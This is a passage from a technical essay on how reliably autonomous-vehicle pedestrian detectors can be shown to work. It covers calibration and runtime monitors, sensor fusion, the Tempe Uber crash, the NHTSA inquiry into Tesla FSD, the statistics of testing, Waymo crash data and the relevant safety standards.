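Timans and colleagues applied the method to detectors in 2024 and tested it on datasets that included street images from Cityscapes and BDD100K. A box's margin depends on its class, which the detector may get wrong, so they first compute a set of plausible classes and then a margin wide enough for all of them. Coverage reached the intended level with fairly tight boxes. As with ECE, however, the guarantee covers only people for whom the detector returned a box.

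Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed in 2022, can cover misses as well. Developers measure the average share of people missed per image, *R̂*, at each confidence threshold *c*, and use the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(c)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

For 999 images and a limit of 5%, the measured share of misses must be at most 4.9%. A detector that returns no box for a fifth of the people can't meet that limit at any threshold, and the calculation shows this before the car goes on the road. In 2025, Andéol and colleagues combined the two steps in a method that first sets a threshold to limit misses and then sets the box margins and class sets, with a guarantee that covers both.

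Distribution shift remains the main obstacle. If developers know how conditions in service differ from those in the calibration data, they can weight each example by the frequency of its conditions in service divided by their frequency in the data. The taxi service has 30% of its encounters at night, but night examples make up only 2% of its dataset, so each gets a weight of 15 and each daytime example gets about 0.71. In a calibration set of 1,000 people, the 20 from night images then carry 30% of the total weight, so the margin depends heavily on very few people. As with miss rates, reweighting can't help with conditions missing from the data.

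Another approach adjusts the failure rate while the system runs, widening the margins after each error. The system therefore has to detect its errors soon after making them. A later frame or a lidar reading may reveal an error, but a car gets no correct label for a person it drove past without detecting.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images and impaired sensors

A runtime monitor checks, while the car drives, whether the detector's input resembles its training data. One common kind works on the features inside the network. Developers record the features of the training images, with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*, and the monitor measures how far the features *z* of each new image lie from them:

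$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The covariance accounts for features that normally rise and fall together, so an unusual combination increases the distance even if each feature is ordinary on its own. Other monitors run several detectors and measure how much their boxes differ. Others use a network trained to reconstruct familiar images and raise an alarm when it reconstructs a new image badly.

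Researchers usually test a monitor on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. They set the alarm level so that it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, then count false alarms on the familiar ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a monitor checking ten frames a second would raise 1,800 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2% of alarms are correct. Requiring ten alarms in a row removes many false ones but takes a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

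Unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign of detection failure. A bright pink car may be new to the detector but easy to find, while a dark coat on an unlit street is common in night images but easy to miss. A better test of a monitor is how many of the detector's misses it catches. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 people, and the monitor flags a fifth of the images, which contain 60 of those misses. If people are spread evenly over the images, the miss rate on unflagged images falls from 10% to 5%, whereas flagging a fifth at random would leave it at 10%.

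Some monitors look for a specific cause of trouble, such as bad weather. Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, trained networks to recognise clear weather, rain, snow, fog and blowing sand from the car's camera. They suggest using the result to set speed, change how much the system relies on each sensor, and adjust the sensitivity of the pedestrian detector. A camera can detect a fog bank that a weather service misses. Because labelled street images of bad weather are scarce, they trained the networks mainly on other kinds of weather photographs and adapted them to unlabelled street images.

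Their method improved recognition on street images, but the test overstates how well it would work on a new road. They report using the target labels only for evaluation, but they also report stopping training based on accuracy on the target images, which requires those labels. The 1,886 test images are divided almost equally among the five classes, whereas most real driving takes place in clear weather, where even a low error rate produces many false alarms. The network also has to choose one of the five classes, which don't include low sun or a dirty lens.

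A weather label also omits the most important information for the planner, the distance at which the detector still works. A car with a detailed map can measure this more directly. If a road sign should be visible at 80 metres but the detector finds it only at 30, visibility has fallen, whatever the cause. Engineers can test such a monitor by spraying the lens, filling a test hall with fog or pointing a lamp at the camera. They record how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm and how far away the detector can still find a dummy pedestrian at that moment.

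### Slowing down, stopping and handing over

The mildest response to an alarm is to slow down. If the detector finds people reliably only up to 25 metres away instead of 45, the safe speed on a slippery road drops from 50 km/h to about 34 km/h, according to the braking formula of Feifel and colleagues. Slowing down works for gradual changes such as thickening fog, but it works badly for sudden glare because the car is already going too fast when the alarm comes.

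Stopping is also risky. Other drivers may hit a car standing in a motorway lane in fog, and a car pulling onto the hard shoulder has to rely on its impaired sensors to check that the shoulder is empty. A remote assistant can help a stationary car but may give the wrong answer, as the one in Austin did about the school bus.

Driver assistance systems hand control back to the driver, who may need several seconds to understand the situation. A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers about 145 metres in five seconds. In the earlier example of fog with 150-metre visibility, a driver who took that long would have almost no distance left to brake for anything at the limit of sight.

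The driver may also be unable to respond. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure marked with cones and flares on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers watch the road, but its owner's manual says this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. If the driver's account is right, an earlier visibility warning would have helped only if it woke him.

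### Sensors that fail for different reasons

A second kind of sensor offers another way out, because it may still work when the camera does not. Lidar works in the dark but badly in fog, since the laser pulse has to travel out and back. If *β* is the fog's thickness, the share of light that survives the round trip to an object at distance *d* is

$$e^{-2\beta d}$$

In fog with an extinction coefficient *β* of 0.02 per metre, a lidar return from an object 45 metres away has 17% of its clear-air strength, while a pedestrian at that distance keeps 41% of their contrast in a camera image. Fog droplets close to the lidar sensor and heavy snow also reflect light back and create false points.

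Radar works in fog because its wavelength is much larger than the droplets, but its angular resolution is coarse. A car radar with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide can separate directions about 0.039 radians apart, which is 1.75 metres at a distance of 45 metres. A pedestrian next to a parked van may therefore merge with it in the radar image. Radar separates moving objects from stationary ones well, but only by the speed at which they approach or recede. It is less reliable for someone walking straight across the road, because their own movement barely changes their distance from the car.

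Thermal cameras record heat, so a person stands out against a cold road at night without any lighting. On a hot afternoon, when the road is as warm as the person's clothes, the contrast can vanish. Ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths these cameras detect, so they have to sit outside the windscreen, where they collect dirt.

Combining sensors can improve detection substantially. In 2015, Hwang and colleagues added thermal images to an older pedestrian detector and lowered its average miss rate by about 15 percentage points on a dataset recorded by day and night. That detector is obsolete, but newer ones still face the lack of light that makes colour images poor at night.

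In 2020, Bijelic and colleagues combined data from cameras, lidar, radar and a camera with its own pulsed infrared light in one detection network. They trained it only on clear weather and tested it on recordings from 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. The network measures how much information each sensor's image contains at each point and relies less on sensors whose images show little detail, as a camera's does in fog. On hard cases, it beat earlier fusion methods by more than 8 points of average precision in light fog, dense fog and snow. The gain was similar in clear weather, so part of it came from a better network rather than from handling fog.

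### Tempe, 2018: detected for 5.6 seconds

Extra sensors help only if the rest of the software uses what they detect. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, lidar and radar hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sets out what the system made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Path the system predicted |
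|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | first radar detection |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | changing between vehicle and other | stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the class changed, the software dropped the object's earlier positions and so lost the evidence that it was moving. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, Herzberg crossed about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between the first lidar detection 5.2 seconds before impact and the first classification as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds. A tracker that had kept those positions could have predicted her path without settling on a class. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account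 for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were causing unnecessary braking. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it was travelling at about 43 mph when the software detected the danger, braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in time if it had braked then.

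Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it and Uber's driving system would not interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The company had removed two automatic safeguards and relied on the driver without effectively supervising her attention. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay.

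### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla stopped fitting radar in 2021 and switched it off in older cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio) and that people drive with eyes and a brain. Human driving shows that light carries enough information to drive at a human level in conditions where people can drive, but people also do badly in fog, and present cameras and networks may not extract that information.

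The argument about noise is better than it may sound. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a car with a typical error of 1 metre and a radar with an error of 3 metres, for instance because the software sometimes matches a radar reading to the wrong object. Averaging the two equally gives an error of 1.58 metres, worse than the camera alone. The best combination weights each sensor by its reliability:

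$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_c^2+1/\sigma_r^2}$$

This gives 0.95 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. A second sensor therefore improves the estimate if the software weights each sensor by its reliability, and can make it worse otherwise. In thick fog, where the camera's error might rise to 10 metres, the same formula gives 2.9 metres with radar.

Cameras are also cheaper, so carmakers can fit them to millions of cars, which then record more of the rare scenes that developers need. Each additional sensor also adds its own distribution shift, as Wang and colleagues found when they moved detectors between lidar datasets.

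Tesla also cites its crash record. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports the company's figure of one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD on, about nine times better than the average American driver's one per 660,000 miles. It is only three times better than the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on, which is one per 2.0 million miles. Nobody has independently audited these numbers, and the FSD figure is for driving under human supervision. Because it is an average over all miles, it also can't show how the system performs in fog or glare.

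Those conditions are the best argument for using several kinds of sensor. When low sun blinds a camera, radar can still measure the distance to the car ahead, whereas a camera-only system has to detect that it is blinded and get the driver to take over in time. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes that Waymo and other developers of driverless cars accept the higher cost of lidar. On present evidence, using extra sensors is the stronger position for these cars, because they have no driver to take over. How much the extra sensors add to reliability depends on how often they fail at the same time, which the next section covers.

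### The inquiry into Tesla's degraded cameras

NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras are impaired. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal. NHTSA is also reviewing six more recent incidents.

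In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Falling back to the driver can't work when the monitor and the detector fail together, as they did in these crashes.

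Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA noted this claim but did not endorse it.

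Nine crashes in such a large fleet do not establish a high crash rate. The true number may be higher, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. A low rate would not show that the monitor works well either, since attentive drivers may have prevented many crashes that the monitor did not.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which its system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla must also list the conditions that the monitor can and cannot recognise, and state how long the system takes to recognise an obscurant after it first appears and then to alert the driver. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The inquiry covers only conditions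 that the car cannot clear for itself. The letter notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness, so much of the accuracy that detectors lose at night is outside the inquiry's scope.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and the radar document, but not for those on detection distances and alert times. The agency has so far not announced a recall or the end of the inquiry. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which it says handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. It did not say how it defines such a case or what it compared the new version with.

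## How much evidence high reliability requires

Tesla's claim about version 15 leaves open how often the system still fails. Estimating a failure rate takes a great deal of test data when the rate must be very low. A developer needs to know both the estimated rate and how confident they can be that the true rate is no higher.

### Why the miss rate has to be so low

If 3,000 robotaxis each pass 300 pedestrians a day closely enough that the car might have to brake, the fleet has 900,000 such encounters a day. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 then misses 90 pedestrians a day. Nearly all of these misses are harmless because the pedestrian stays on the pavement. But if one in 1,000 of the missed pedestrians walks into the car's path, the fleet has an undetected pedestrian in front of a moving car about every 11 days.

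Even at 30 km/h, such a miss can kill or seriously injure someone, and nobody can undo the error afterwards.

Misses also cluster in particular conditions, as the large losses at night show, so a low average miss rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one of them. If 2% of encounters happen in rain at night and every miss occurs there, an overall miss rate of 1 in 10,000 means a rate of 1 in 200 on rainy nights.

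Together, these points support requiring a very low miss rate, shown with high confidence, in every condition in which the service operates. The assumption most open to dispute is that a miss leads to a collision, because a tracker, another sensor or the pedestrian may still prevent the crash. That changes how low the miss rate has to be, but evidence is still needed in each condition.

### What a test without a miss proves

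Suppose a detector misses each person with probability *p*, and a test contains *n* people who count as independent trials. The chance that the detector finds all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% upper bound, evaluators look for the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

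A perfect score would be even less likely at any higher miss rate. The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.

The CityPersons validation images contain 348 foreground pedestrians, so a perfect score shows only that a detector's miss rate is below 3/348, or about 0.9%. Of the detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained, 37 found all 348, but combining their results does not tighten the bound, because they were all tested on the same people. The true bound is higher than 0.9%, since each detector's confidence threshold was tuned on those people.

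Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and as many again for each condition that needs its own claim. The five light levels and five kinds of weather in the earlier coverage table form 25 combinations, which would require 750,000 encounters. Any miss during the test raises the requirement further:

| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Encounters needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
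|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

A detector's true miss rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

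A perfect score is weaker evidence when the developer has made several attempts. A developer who runs ten fresh tests on detectors that all miss 1 in 10,000 has a 40% chance of at least one perfect score. Evaluators therefore need to know about the failed tests as well as the successful one.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

A detector's misses tend to persist from one frame to the next, so 30 frames of one pedestrian, filmed over three seconds at ten frames a second, add less evidence towards the 30,000 than 30 different pedestrians would. Caltech has 13,674 labelled pedestrian boxes but only 1,273 different people. If a detector found every one of them, counting boxes would give an upper bound of 0.02% on its miss rate, while counting people would give 0.24%, about 11 times as high. Even counting people overstates the evidence, because pedestrians filmed on the same evening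 share the same rain and dirty lens.

Si, Krini and colleagues (2022), in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, make the optimistic assumption explicitly. They take a detector with an average precision of 90.2%, treat that as its chance of being right in each frame, and accept an object if at least two of three independent frames show it:

$$3(0.902)^2(0.098)+(0.902)^3=0.973$$

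The apparent improvement to 97.3% assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. If four-fifths of the 9.8% who go undetected in a given frame are people the detector misses in every frame, voting can't help them, and the detection rate rises only to 92.0%. The starting figure is also doubtful, because average precision isn't a detection probability.

Even a long run without failure can be misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. They compared a model with independent decisions to one in which each outcome depends on the one before. For an assessor with some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence in the monitor first rose as successes accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long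 run without failure may come from either a reliable monitor or easy conditions that haven't yet changed.

### Evidence from another city or season

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. In the taxi service example, 2% of test encounters are at night, compared with 30% of real ones. A perfect score on 30,000 encounters bounds the average miss rate at 1 in 10,000, but if all the misses occur at night, the night miss rate could be as high as 1 in 200. The overall rate in service could then reach 0.3 × 0.5%, or about 1 in 670, which is 15 times the bound from the test. The calculation gives no bound for a city or a kind of weather missing from the test.

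Discarding the old evidence would be wasteful if the new conditions are probably easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work out how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor wants to support a weaker claim, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

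Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding those 1,000 winter scenarios raises worst-case confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds less and less.

The numbers are illustrative. A developer expanding from Phoenix to a snowy city can't reasonably assume that the new city is no worse. The method also assumes that the vehicle stays the same, so it doesn't yet cover retraining the detector, which can change its failures even in the same city.

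### Two sensors and the misses they share

Redundancy may reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Demonstrating each channel's rate takes only 3,000 encounters without a miss, whereas demonstrating the combined rate directly would take 3 million.

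The calculation fails quickly if some misses have a common cause, such as heavy snow. Let *β* be the share of each channel's misses that also affect the other:

$$P(\text{both miss})=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 5%, the combined rate is about 0.000051, or 1 in 20,000, which is about 50 times one in a million. Shared misses account for nearly all of the combined rate.

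Two sensors can miss the same person even when no single cause disables both. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and in those each sensor independently misses one person in ten, while neither misses anyone in the other encounters. Each sensor then misses 1 person in 1,000 on average, and both miss the same person at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is 100 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying the two average miss rates.

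Showing that shared misses are rare also takes a lot of data. To show that *β* is below 5%, the developer needs about 60 camera misses, all of which the lidar caught. If the camera misses 1 person in 1,000, collecting them takes about 60,000 encounters. The developer can then claim that both sensors miss the same person at most once in 20,000 encounters. But the 3/*n* rule gives the same bound directly from 60,000 encounters without a joint miss. Redundancy makes the car safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of encounters a random road test needs to demonstrate a given level of safety.

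Engineers can reduce shared misses by choosing channels that have little in common. Two networks trained on the same labels may both have learned to ignore wheelchair users, even if one uses camera images and the other lidar points. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point to safety subsystems with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. These may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Such a subsystem still depends on its sensors, and engineers will learn more about shared misses from tests in heavy snow or glare than from random driving.

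### From pedestrians to deaths per mile

The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three different claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
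|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimate is within 20% of a true rate equal to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its formula is

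$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where *λ*₀ is the human rate, *λ*₁ the car's lower rate, and the two numbers set the confidence and the chance of detection. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so the closer a car is to human performance, the more driving it takes to tell them apart. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years for 275 million miles and about 500 years for 11 billion.

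Fleets are now much larger. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company had over 270 million by the end of June. At 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would take 55 years. Waymo's total is close to 275 million, but reaching that figure would not establish the claim, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies in those miles, that the system does not change, and that the miles resemble American driving as a whole.

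Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would cut the requirement to about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. This is a sensible point about people inside the car, but pedestrians lack those protections, and a system could have few minor collisions while still failing to detect people in the dark.

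### Starting from what the developer already knows

Kalra and Paddock's method does not use earlier evidence, such as simulations or a well-verified emergency stop. Bayesian inference uses such evidence to set a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then updates that distribution with the test results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when a test contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior they chose.

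Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a target *ε*. The method then considers every prior consistent with that belief and reports the lowest confidence any of them gives. After *n* miles without a failure, worst-case confidence that the rate is below the required bound *p* is

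$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where *θ* is the assessor's initial confidence. In the worst case, a good system only just meets its target and a bad one is only just unacceptable, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

Suppose the required bound is the human death rate and the target is a rate 100 times lower. A developer who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the bound, compared with 275 million without the prior. Starting at 50% confidence requires 273 million miles, almost no saving, and starting at 10% requires 476 million. The saving comes entirely from earlier evidence, so a developer who has never tested in rain at night has no good reason to start at 90%.

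Failures during the test greatly increase the mileage needed to demonstrate reliability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compared several statistical methods for calculating the required mileage after one death and after 43, and found it "prohibitively high" in every case.

The logs also have to distinguish the kinds of failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Recovering 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the analysis separates missed dangers from false alarms, roughly a thousand times as many as if it combines them. Under a weaker starting assumption, no finite number is enough. A method that is conservative about the failure rate can therefore still be too optimistic if the logs omit the type of failure.

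### Does the car only need to beat human drivers?

The public accepts human drivers on the road even though they also miss pedestrians. From this point of view, the vehicle as a whole should be judged by whether it causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, and a rigid demand on the detector may delay a car that is already safer. Kalra and Paddock similarly note that if their own tests failed to recognise a safer car, the error would needlessly prolong the risks of human driving.

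Lowering the miss rate also increases needless emergency braking, as Si and colleagues note. Suppose a lower confidence threshold prevents one pedestrian injury in 10 million miles but adds one needless emergency stop every 1,000 miles. If one in 5,000 of those stops injures someone in a rear-end collision, the change causes two injuries for each one it prevents. Uber's one-second braking delay was a dangerous way to address this problem.

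This objection is valid against any miss rate chosen without considering the rest of the vehicle. Developers should derive the miss rate from an acceptable rate of injuries, allowing for what the tracker, other sensors and planner can correct. The objection is much weaker as a defence of relying on averages. A taxi service can keep its cars off the road on rainy nights, so a large margin over human drivers by day does not justify driving at night with a detector that does worse than they do.

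### What the fleet crash comparisons show

Waymo provides the largest body of evidence on whether driverless cars beat human drivers. An early comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all of them Waymo employees, covered 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company's figures to June 2026 cover 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the other two columns follow approximately:

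| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's own crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 | 94 | 6 or 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 | 44 | 8 |

Chance can't explain the pedestrian result. If the true count is seven and the human benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 97%. The main doubt is about the benchmark, which the company's own researchers helped choose. According to Quartz (2026), the research is peer-reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

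Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across the four markets combined, but in Austin its rate was higher than that of human drivers. The Austin result, which could reflect chance or a real difference, is not visible in the combined figure.

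These comparisons are good evidence that the whole system has caused far fewer injuries than human drivers would have in the places and conditions where Waymo chose to operate. They are weak evidence about detection, because the crash counts include collisions that were another driver's fault, and a good planner or a second sensor can keep the count low even if one detector often misses people. The comparisons also don't extend to a new city.

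Even in its present cities, Waymo has driven too few miles in rain at night to show whether its system injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do in those conditions. If 2% of its miles fall in those conditions, that makes 5.4 million miles, in which the average human rate would produce about 1.9 crashes with an injured pedestrian. A system that only matched the average human rate would still have a 15% chance of no such crashes in those miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the system does better than that rate would take about 8.6 million miles in rain at night without such a crash.

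Fleet recordings could answer the question about detection with far less driving. If cars pass one pedestrian a mile on average, and 2% of those encounters happen in rain at night, the 50 million miles driven in a quarter would include a million such encounters. Evaluators could pick moments from those drives at random, have people use data from all the sensors to label every pedestrian within braking distance, and count how many the detector missed. They would have to choose the moments without using the detector's output, because otherwise the sample would leave out pedestrians the detector never found. If the detector missed none of about 30,000 different pedestrians, that would support a claim that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 in rain at night in those cities. The published crash comparisons don't include such a count.

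## What safety standards and vehicle tests demand of detectors

None of the main safety standards for road vehicles sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors. Developers have to choose a figure themselves, justify it and show that the detector meets it. In vehicle tests, by contrast, regulators and rating organisations set the speeds, put a dummy in front of the car and record whether the car hits it, without examining the detector.

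### Four standards and the numbers they leave open

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. A worse rating requires a stricter development process. At the strictest level, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. But a detector that misses a wheelchair user because its training images contained none has no fault in this sense, since its chip and code work as designed.

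ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that blinds the camera, and judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system, perhaps by adding radar, or exclude low sun from the operational design domain (ODD). They then test the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for others until they judge the remaining risk small enough.

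Two newer documents deal more directly with learned models and driverless cars. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and extends the requirements to training data. The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600 in 2020. This standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

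| Standard | Hazards covered | What developers must produce | Numbers set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in hardware and software | hazard ratings and a development process to match | targets for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | poor performance without a fault | triggering conditions, test results and their own risk target | no miss rate |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | errors of AI models | requirements on model and data, and an argument that both are adequate | no miss rate |
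| UL 4600 | anything that could make driverless operation unsafe | a safety case and an independent assessment of it | no miss rate |

Leaving a maximum miss rate out of a standard is reasonable because the right figure depends on the rest of the vehicle, but it also lets two companies follow the same standard while accepting very different risks.

A hazard's rating also depends on whether the vehicle has a driver. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and needless emergency braking as almost uncontrollable. In a driverless taxi nobody can correct either error, so a safety case for driver assistance doesn't apply to the taxi, even with the same detector on the same road.

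### From a pedestrian crossing to a list of images

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn a requirement on a car into requirements on training images. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of York, start from the requirement that the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their operational design domain (ODD) is British roads in daylight and variable weather.

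| Applies to | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | find people on or close to the crossing from 50 metres away | the car needs that distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| Detector | miss a person in no more than one frame in five | later software ignores single-frame changes |
| Detector | place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position | this leaves a sufficient safety margin |
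| Labels | boxes contain the whole person and are at most 10% too large | position errors are measured against the labels |
| Images | cover the range of distances at which the car must decide | people look smaller from further away |
| Images | include the effects of known failures, such as a scratched lens | the detector has to cope with worn parts |

The reasoning behind the 50-metre distance doesn't quite hold. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by about 20 km/h each second, so a car at 60 km/h stops in three seconds. It averages 30 km/h while braking and so covers 25 metres. The car would need 50 metres if it braked at half that rate, or if the brakes acted after a delay of 1.5 seconds. The discrepancy makes the requirement more cautious, and readers can find it only because the paper states its assumptions.

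The researchers then checked JAAD, a public collection of street videos, against their list of requirements. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so some types of British crossing are missing. They show no people with disabilities, nobody running and no fog. Most pedestrians are very close to the car, although the main requirement concerns people 50 metres away. The dataset fails many of the requirements, and the researchers conclude that it is not sufficient for this use.

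The detector trained on it had a log-average miss rate (LAMR) of 8.0% for unobstructed people 100 to 200 pixels tall and 46.8% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, the smallest group in the test. If the car's camera has a 50-degree field of view, an adult 50 metres away is about 47 pixels tall, so the people the car must detect in time to stop would appear slightly smaller than those in that group.

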